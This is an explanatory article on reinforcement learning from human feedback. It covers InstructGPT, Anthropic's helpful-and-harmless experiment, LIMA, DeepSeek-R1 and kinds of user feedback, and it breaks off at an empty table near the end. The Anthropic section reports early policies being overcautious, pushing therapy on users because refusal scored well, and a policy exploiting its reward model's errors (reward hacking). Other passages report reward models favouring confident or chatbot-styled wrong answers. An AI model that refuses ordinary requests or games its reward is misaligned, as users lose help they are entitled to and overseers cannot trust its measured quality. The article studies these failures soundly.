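# User Feedback and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in General-Purpose Language Assistants

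## Language models, assistants and the people who judge them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model to produce responses that people judge better. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they usually use a second model that learns to score responses as people would. "Human feedback" can mean ratings from a contractor who judges a batch of responses by written rules, or a thumbs-up from a user who has just had an email rewritten, and much of the confusion about RLHF comes from treating these two kinds of feedback as the same.

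### Predicting text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates the training with the words "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and produces probabilities for the next word. The training program compares them with the word that follows, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that "had" becomes more probable after "Mary". Then it does the same for "Mary had", and so on through trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word.

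A model with only this training is a base model. It can hold a great deal of information, since predicting the word after "the actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named" takes the actress's name. But nothing in the training marks a question as a request. Take an invented prompt:

> How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?

A base model might continue it like this:

> How do I get red wine out of a carpet? How do I stop a wool jumper from shrinking? Browse all 214 questions in Laundry and Stains.

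An assistant should continue it more like this:

> Let the wax harden and scrape off what you can. Then lay a paper towel over the mark and press it with a warm iron, so that the paper soaks up the rest.

The list of questions is a good prediction of web text, because many pages look like that, but it doesn't help someone who needs to get wax off a tablecloth.

A base model may continue a prompt instead of answering it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the line came from an exam, according to CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well begin writing similar phrases. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a request in French for a short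 story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, none of which included a frog. Given a piece of code and a question about one of its variables, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so a base model can act as an assistant, but unreliably. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants".

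A base model's output depends heavily on the layout of the prompt. Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, points out that a base model may well continue "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" with "Paris", because that pattern is common and the next word in it is usually the answer. The model may also continue past the answer. Slides from a 2026 course at the University of Washington show a base model that receives "Q: What is 2+2? A:", answers "Four", adds that differentiating it gives 0, and then produces a passage in Chinese about relativity. Careful prompting narrows the gap between a base model and one trained with RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of it that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and people judging the outputs preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to make it follow instructions,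 that figure fell to 71%.

### The vocabulary of training

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on much less data, for a narrower purpose. A base model fine-tuned on Shakespeare's plays writes more like Shakespeare, and one fine-tuned on questions followed by good answers starts to answer questions. This takes little extra computing: for the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues used about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) on the fine-tuning runs, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI concluded in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that, with so little computing and data, the procedure can teach the model few new abilities and mostly "unlocks" ones that were already there but hard to bring out by prompting.

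The other terms come from reinforcement learning, a field much older than chatbots. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert introduces them using a thermostat as an example. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation, such as "turn the heater on if the room is below 70°F". A reward is a number that indicates how good an action was. In this example, the reward is positive whenever the room stays near the target temperature. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, so nobody needs to demonstrate the right action. The policy chooses an action, the action earns a reward, and training makes actions that earned more reward more likely.

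For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. If it answers "Is a tomato a fruit?" with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, those two probabilities are its policy for that prompt, and training can only shift them. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual form of RLHF treats a whole response as a single action with a single reward, and takes the next prompt from a dataset whatever the response was. The thermostat, by contrast, changes the temperature it faces next with every action.

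Trial and error can carry a policy a long way from where it began, so developers need to measure how far it has moved. For this they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is the sum, over every possible response x, of the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, weighted by the new probability. If the original model split evenly between "Yes" and "No" on the tomato question, and the trained policy says "Yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the original model had said "Yes" only 1% of the time, the same 90% would give about 3.8, ten times as much. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows fastest when the policy often gives responses that the original model almost never produced.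 Swapping the two distributions changes the result, so the divergence isn't quite a distance, though people often call it one. RLHF normally subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. This KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference model, usually the one that the reinforcement learning started from.

### Any request, in ordinary language

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed working towards a "general-purpose, text-based assistant" that would be helpful, honest and harmless. Being general-purpose is the demanding part, because one model has to respond to whatever people type in ordinary language, including requests its developers did not foresee, whereas a translation program has a single task known in advance.

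Ouyang and colleagues sorted a set of prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent before ChatGPT existed. Of these, 46% were requests to generate text, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for brainstorming. The rest included chat, rewriting, summarizing, classifying and extracting information. The researchers also gave examples modelled on real prompts, including a request for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career and one for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal.

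Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for some tasks a program can calculate it. A few lines of code can establish who won a game of Go. A program can also check that the prime numbers below 20 add up to 77, or run a piece of software against a set of tests, and developers now do a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks like these. Programs can check parts of ordinary requests too. If someone wants a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g, a program can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good. CSET judges that it would be nearly impossible to program a reward by hand for "follow instructions, without producing toxic, damaging, or harmful outputs".

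The aims also conflict, and their weight depends on circumstances. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but asked the people doing the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They also tried having people mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because it took too much guesswork about how somebody would use the text. For example, a string of insults is bad output for a customer-service bot but useful to an engineer who needs examples to train an insult filter.

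So developers ask people to judge responses instead. This relies on judging being easier than doing, as most of us can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. People do not have to agree for this to work. The contractors who judged outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, when choosing at random would give roughly half. The method still uses a formula, because the model that learns to score responses from thousands of such judgements is itself a formula, with billions of fitted numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Its scores may not match what people care about. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy", and notes that people's preferences shift with the way an interface displays the choices and perhaps with how many examples they have already judged that day.

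### Raters, users and AI graders

Judgements of a response can come from a person hired to give them, from the person who asked for it, or from another AI model.

Raters are hired workers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data company, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive or harmful content. They followed written guidelines and took hard cases to a chat room where the researchers answered questions. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was shaped by the preferences of this group and of the researchers who instructed it, rather than by "human values" at large. The raters also had to guess what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, because they couldn't see where the prompt came from. Their work is expensive.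 Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and describes a contract of about half a million dollars as a smaller one.

Users are in nearly the opposite position to paid raters. They know what they meant, and they can often find out whether the answer worked, for example by checking whether the suggested method removed wax from a tablecloth. But they follow no guidelines and give feedback only when they want to, and someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may struggle to notice a confident mistake. The company doesn't pay users for their feedback and has little control over what that feedback means.

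An AI grader is a language model that receives a prompt, one or more responses and some instructions, and returns a judgement. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the first well-documented use of this at scale. People wrote a list of principles, and a model chose the better of two responses according to one of them. Each judgement costs less than a cent. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. On this view, people's errors tend to cancel out, whereas a grader that favours its own style of writing will favour it every time. The rule seems to understate human bias, because the same book lists several biases that human judges share, such as favouring longer answers and answers that agree with them, and shared biases do not cancel out however many raters a company hires. AI graders now supply much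 of the feedback in what is still called RLHF, but the mix of human and AI feedback behind the leading models is not public.

The original RLHF method used hired raters, although many people assume from the term "human feedback" that the model learns from clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. In the November 2022 post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI described "human AI trainers" who wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The comparisons for the scoring model came from these trainers' chats with the chatbot before its public release.

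Users contributed to InstructGPT by supplying prompts. Most of the requests that raters worked on came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website, where they saw a recurring notice that their data might be used for training. These customers influenced what the model practised on, while the raters decided what counted as a good response. The mathematics of RLHF does not require this division of labour. A scoring model can be fitted equally readily to verdicts from a contractor, a customer or a machine, so the label RLHF alone is not enough to tell whose judgement went into a model.

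## How human feedback turns a text predictor into a general assistant

InstructGPT set the pattern for turning a base model into an assistant. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues built it from GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote good responses, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked responses that the model had written, and a second model learned to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 on further prompts with reinforcement learning, using the second model's score as the reward. Earlier projects had also trained models on human preferences, first with simulated robots and Atari games and later with summaries, but each had a narrow task, while InstructGPT had to handle the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers.

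### Learning from demonstrations

At first, OpenAI had almost no instructions to train on. GPT-3 didn't follow instructions reliably, so customers rarely sent it any. Contractors therefore wrote both the instructions and the answers. They invented tasks, wrote instructions accompanied by several worked examples, and wrote prompts based on what people on OpenAI's waiting list had said they wanted the model for. OpenAI released a model trained on this material as a beta in early 2021. Customers then began to send it real instructions, which OpenAI could use in the next round of training.

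Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training on demonstrations like these. The model still learns to predict the next word, as in its original training, but now in text written by contractors. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

SFT's weakness is that it measures only how closely the model matches one person's wording. Suppose the demonstration for the candle-wax question begins "Let the wax harden". One model might have started with "Wait until the wax is hard" and another with "Pour bleach on it". If both gave the contractor's words the same probability, both get the same correction, even though only the second answer would ruin the tablecloth. InstructGPT's training showed a version of this problem. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model was getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is normally a reason to stop training. But people's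 ratings of its responses kept improving with further passes, so the researchers made 16 passes.

### From rankings to a score

In the second step, the contractors ranked the model's responses instead of writing their own, with between four and nine responses for each prompt. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons (9 × 8 / 2) and is much quicker than judging 36 pairs separately. The training set for this step had about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many ranked pairs. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

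The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer produces a single number for a prompt and a response, instead of a probability for every possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) even when the policy had 175 billion, because training with a larger reward model was less stable.

Rankings contain no numbers, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the probability of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

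P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal reward scores, the probability that a person prefers one over the other is 50%. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Chess Elo ratings follow the same curve on a different scale, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

Training then makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible under this formula, by minimizing a loss:

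loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

InstructGPT's version averages this loss over all the pairs in a ranking. In the wax question, there is a single pair: response A recommends scraping off the wax and ironing the rest into a paper towel, and response B recommends a hot wash. If a half-trained reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater will choose A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training pushes the scores a little further apart. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the scores together about 2.7 times as hard.

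If 100 raters judge this pair and 73 choose A, the 73 weak pushes and 27 strong ones cancel out, so the gap stays at 1. With 95 votes for A, it would widen to about 3. The method therefore still works when raters disagree, because the reward model can represent their disagreement as a small gap.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The reward model correctly predicted about 72% of the choices of contractors whose rankings were in its training data, and about 70% of the choices of other contractors. Since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, the model predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would.

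### Practising against the score

The contractors have no part in the third step. The training program picks a prompt, the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and training adjusts it to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. The policy now gives the response a probability of π(y|x), and the SFT model gave it π_SFT(y|x). Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, so the second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If the policy writes a 100-token response in which each token is 1.5 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the logarithm is about 40.5 and the penalty is 0.81. The change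 improves the objective only if it raises the score by more than that. The penalty discourages the policy from writing text very different from the SFT model's, where the reward model's scores are less reliable because it learned from responses that resemble the SFT model's.

An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the adjustments. It uses another network, which starts as a copy of the reward model and predicts how well the policy will score. PPO makes a response's tokens more probable when the response scores better than predicted, and less probable when it scores worse. It keeps each round of changes small by giving the policy no further benefit in that round once a token's probability has moved by 20% in the rewarded direction. InstructGPT's policy generated about 256,000 responses to 31,000 prompts, so it answered each prompt roughly eight times. Some later methods,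 such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

The training prompts came from two groups of people, in very different proportions at each step. This breakdown is from Ouyang and colleagues:

| Step | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Who or what wrote the responses | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
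| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | Contractors | Contractors, by choosing what to write |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Mostly the SFT model | Contractors' rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | The policy | The reward model |

Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all the prompts for reinforcement learning, but they did not judge the model's responses. OpenAI limited each customer to about 200 prompts, filtered out personal information, and left out prompts from products that businesses had built on the model.

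### What InstructGPT achieved

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and asked contractors which responses they preferred. The contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

That result, like the 85% preference for the full-sized InstructGPT over GPT-3, shows the effect of the whole procedure. A comparison with the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations better shows what rankings and reinforcement learning add. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time.

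Researchers had already built large collections of training data with instructions from public language tasks, such as classifying reviews and answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, even though InstructGPT had learned from far fewer prompts. This is probably because public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can grade. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

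Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the 40 contractors who both produced its training data and judged its outputs. They hired more contractors, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, and this new group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original one. The preference was therefore not limited to the original 40. But the new contractors came from the same two suppliers, so the result doesn't show much about how well the model suits people unlike them.

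InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Other faults seem to come from the human judgments used to train it. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that there was no way to predict it accurately, then listed factors such as the size and density of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain things. The reward model had probably learned to score hedging highly even when the answer was not uncertain.

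Training also lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Raising the KL penalty didn't fully fix this, and it reduced the reward considerably. A better fix was to have the model also predict ordinary text from GPT-3's training data during reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the lost performance, and contractors liked the responses no less, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. The models OpenAI called InstructGPT include this additional training.

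### Why the result is a general assistant

None of these three steps is specific to poems, tax or tablecloths, yet the resulting assistant handles all of them. The easiest part to explain is the supply of feedback. Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so contractors can cover more kinds of task with judgements than with demonstrations, and can reward answers better than their own. But they still need some expertise. A contractor who can follow neither of two proofs can't rank them, and OpenAI told its contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise.

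The single score also lets different tasks share one training process. If a developer used one measure for poems and another for summaries, each new kind of request would need its own measure. A reward model takes any prompt and response and returns a number. It learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so the rankings don't establish whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good summary. This comparison isn't needed for training, because the policy only has to learn which response is better for a given prompt. But the reward model does have to learn qualities that recur across tasks, such as doing what the prompt asked, and a general assistant needs those qualities. InstructGPT's prompts were more than 96% English, yet it could often follow instructions in other languages.

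The third advantage is that the model is corrected on its own responses. During SFT it only continues text that a competent person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including mistakes that no demonstration covered. Rankings and reinforcement learning both use responses that the model produces. Lambert says an important assumption in the field is that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, because different models tend to respond differently. He also points out that the chosen response needn't be right. The model can still learn from a comparison of two wrong answers to a maths question if one is less wrong.

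It is still an open question how much of this is new ability and how much is better use of old ability. If OpenAI is right that the training mostly unlocks what the base model could already do, all these judgements may not be necessary.

### A helpful and harmless assistant, and ChatGPT

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published a similar experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model. At every turn they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from there. The workers were paid, but they were judging answers to their own questions, so they were more like users than OpenAI's contractors were.

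Anthropic also gave the workers much less guidance, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The researchers didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The reward model learned from these choices to favour confident answers. In one test, which asked how US presidential elections work, it strongly favoured a fluent explanation with wrong numbers over a response that admitted to not knowing.

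The project did not use contractor-written demonstrations. It started with a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if a set of sample conversations with a good assistant came before every prompt. So another method can replace InstructGPT's first step, provided it gets the model to respond like an assistant.

For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the *more* harmful of two responses. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. A reward model trained on both kinds of data could predict both, and larger models did this better. But early policies were too cautious, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well, and because workers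 had always picked the more harmful response, the conversations contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. They partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts.

They also measured how far a reward model can be trusted. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Early on, the policy's scores rose on both reward models. After about 150,000 training samples the scores diverged, with the reward model used for training scoring the policy higher than the other did. By then the policy was partly exploiting errors specific to that reward model, a mild case of reward hacking. They proposed continuing to collect feedback as the policy changed. For about five weeks, they gave crowdworkers updated policies roughly once a week and trained new reward models on the results. In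 a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a policy trained on this fresher mixture to one trained only on comparisons from the earliest model.

After RLHF, the larger models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher on standard tests when the prompt included no worked examples and about the same when it did. The small models scored lower. RLHF therefore does not inevitably cause the losses in ability seen in InstructGPT, though the two projects differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered.

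ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI trained it with InstructGPT's method, but used conversations instead of single requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) calls RLHF "a key ingredient" of that release, which seems right. But ChatGPT's popularity is poor evidence about the training method, because ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat window, while InstructGPT had been available mainly to developers for most of that year.

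### Are a thousand good examples enough?

If the base model already has the abilities, perhaps it needs only a few good examples of how an assistant responds, and the rankings, reward models and PPO are unnecessary. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for this in *LIMA*. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, without preference data or reinforcement learning.

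LIMA's results were impressive for so little data. People compared its responses with those of other models on 300 prompts and judged LIMA's equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 58% against Google's Bard and in 43% against GPT-4. The researchers also examined 50 of LIMA's responses more closely and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and 25 were excellent.

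The comparison with DaVinci003 can't show how much training on human preferences adds, because the two models were built on different base models. A proper test would train the same base model with and without human preferences. InstructGPT included such a test, and the model trained with preferences won 73% of the time. But half of the demonstrations that OpenAI's contractors wrote for their own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, while LIMA's responses mostly ran to hundreds of tokens. InstructGPT's preference training may have looked so good partly because the demonstrations were so short, which would support Zhou and colleagues.

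LIMA also used more human judgement than its 1,000 examples suggest. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated questions and the top answer to each, provided it had a score of at least 10. Another 150 examples came from popular posts on Reddit. More than half of the dataset therefore came from material that ordinary readers had voted for, which the researchers then filtered or picked from. LIMA doesn't show that a developer can do without human preferences, because they helped select the examples before training started.

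Later work found that models do learn style quickly, but reasoning more slowly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, whereas reasoning errors kept falling as more were added. They also trained one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers, it picked the LIMA copy's 84% of the time and the maths copy's less than 1% of the time.

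That last result weakens LIMA's evidence, which rested mostly on comparisons of this kind, but it is also a problem for RLHF. If a judge can prefer a wrong answer because it reads like a chatbot's, then a reward model trained on such judgements will reward the style as well. The judge was an AI model, and people might have checked the sums more carefully. But Bai's crowdworkers favoured answers with broken links, which suggests that people often wouldn't check.

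Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides used vague words like "knowledge" differently. They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given level of performance, counted as the length of the shortest program that does it. That program may include examples, changes to the model's parameters or a clever prompt. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. But getting a base model's best performance typically took megabytes or gigabytes, while models with further training reached the same level with far shorter programs. On this account, Zhou and colleagues were right that most of what an assistant needs is in the base model, but they understated how hard some of it is to extract.

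In experiments with a one-billion-parameter model, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found a similar split. A minimal set of demonstrations taught the model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. The evidence supports a modest version of the LIMA claim, in which a small set of good examples is enough to make a base model respond like an assistant. Making the responses correct, or better than the examples, takes more data or a reward. In recent models, much of that reward comes from sources other than people.

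### Human preferences beside automatic checks

Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on rewards that a program can calculate. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model, skipped SFT, and rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers were right, those four became more probable and the other twelve less probable. The group average replaces the network that predicts scores in PPO. The model's single-attempt accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

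No human judged an answer in that run, and the resulting model was not a good assistant. It mixed English and Chinese within a response, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open questions. To make the released model, R1, the researchers added demonstrations in a conversational style and, later, reward models for helpfulness and safety. They also rewarded it for keeping to one language because people prefer readable text, even though this slightly lowered its test results.

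An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, made the helpfulness comparisons for those reward models, which DeepSeek describes as capturing human preferences. It judged each pair of responses four times, with their order shuffled, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. A model that estimates what people like is much easier to fool than a program that checks a sum, and longer training against the helpfulness and safety rewards could lead to reward hacking, so the researchers used those rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

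In the published recipes, programs fairly consistently check the tasks they can, and reward models score the rest. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives creative writing as an example of a task with no definite right answer, for which DeepSeek uses a reward model. Such a model needs no reference answer, as *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes, so it can also score open-ended conversation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, places RLHF after the long stages of training on checkable tasks, to improve instruction following and "overall interaction quality". Developers can leave preferences out when none of the tasks are open-ended. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning, and that a reward model would only have added noise.

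The line between the two kinds of reward has also become less clear. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists chat and safety alongside maths and code in a single stage of training on "verifiable" rewards. Reward models have changed too. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores and ranks them. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA prefers this type to Bradley–Terry models on the grounds that it handles unfamiliar responses better and is harder to exploit.

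Human judgements still enter these systems, but often indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that uses no new human labels. Its developers downloaded a ready-made reward model and trained their policy on prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote for Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiment, but did not use the crowdworkers' choices between responses.

It's hard to know how typical this is. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and the companies behind the leading closed models publish even less. He adds that much of the paid human work now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. I don't take the phrase "human preferences" in the public recipes at face value, because it can mean a person's new judgement, an old one, or an AI model's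 prediction of one.

NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3 (a set of comparisons by human annotators), machine-generated safety data, and some of the votes cast on Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and pick the better response. Arena's visitors judge answers to their own questions, so users supplied some of the judgments as well as the prompts, unlike with InstructGPT.

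## What each kind of feedback tells the model

A contractor's ranking, a vote on Arena and a thumbs-up in ChatGPT are all human feedback, but a developer can learn different things from each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines a type of feedback broadly, as a kind of interaction through which people reveal something about what they prefer. The types are easiest to tell apart when they all concern the same answer. Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and the assistant responds:

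> Let the wax harden and scrape off what you can. Then lay a paper towel over the mark and press it with an iron on its highest setting. Wash the cloth as usual.

The method works on cotton, but this user's tablecloth is polyester, which an iron on its highest setting can melt. The user didn't mention the fabric, so a rater reading the exchange can't know what it is.

### Nine kinds of feedback on one answer

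Binary feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer. After a thumbs-down, the developer knows the user was unhappy, but not whether the iron melted the cloth, the answer was too long or the user wanted a product to buy. Some interfaces let the user give a reason. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that showed a menu after each thumbs-down, with options for off-topic, nonsensical, rude and spam-like responses.

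For a pairwise preference, the person compares the answer with a second one, say one that recommends a hot wash, and picks the better of the two. Raters often choose from a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point version that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version that has no tie option. Developers usually discard the grades before they train the reward model and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

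This has made the word "binary" confusing. Lambert calls the simplified choice a "binary signal", and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls A-or-B choices "binary preferences". To interpret the word in a paper, a reader needs to know whether the person judged one response or two, since a thumbs-down on the ironing answer and a vote for the hot wash mean different things.

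A ranking puts several answers in order, with the ironing answer perhaps second of four. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) considers rankings more informative than pairs and about as easy to collect, but points out that both omit how strongly the person prefers one answer, and why. Omitting the strength of a preference can change which answer wins. In an example from *Open Problems*, an evaluator always values answer A at 1. The evaluator values answer B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the other 60% and values it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a model trained on them would learn to prefer A, even though B's average value is 4.

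A numerical rating, such as 3 out of 5, lets a person express degree, but it is hard to decide what a 3 means. According to *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023), a choice contains less information than a rating, but some researchers have found that people make choices more easily and accurately. Ratings also depend on what else is on the screen. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that in 58% of 500 comparisons, the result of scoring two answers side by side was inconsistent with ratings of the same answers one at a time.

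A rater can also score several qualities separately, giving the ironing answer 5 for clarity, 4 for completeness and 2 for safety. That narrows down the fault, but someone still has to decide how much each quality counts before the scores can be combined into one reward. The rater can narrow it down further by highlighting a passage, such as "on its highest setting", but can't highlight an omission, such as the answer's failure to ask about the fabric.

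A user can write a comment such as "My tablecloth is polyester and the iron melted it", which gives the fault, the reason and a fact that no rater had. But comments are the hardest kind of feedback to turn into a number, because people write imprecisely and, as *Open Problems* notes, use language differently across cultures. A corrected answer, with "on a low setting" in place of "on its highest setting", is easier to use because the developer can treat it as the preferred answer in a pairwise comparison with the original. However, a correction takes more effort than a click, and its value depends on the writer's skill.

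All of these are explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is what the developer infers from behaviour, such as copying the answer, asking for another one or closing the window. A user who closes the window may have solved the problem or given up. A reply is ambiguous too. The experiments in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used several such signs to choose a chatbot's responses. Favouring responses likely to get a reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people reply to provocation.

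A follow-up question can make implicit feedback explicit. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT users who had regenerated a response could then mark the new one as better, the same or worse. This rating directly compares the two responses, while regenerating alone may reflect some dissatisfaction or just curiosity.

| Kind of feedback | What the person judges | Who usually gives it | Cost | What it leaves out |
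|---|---|---|---|---|
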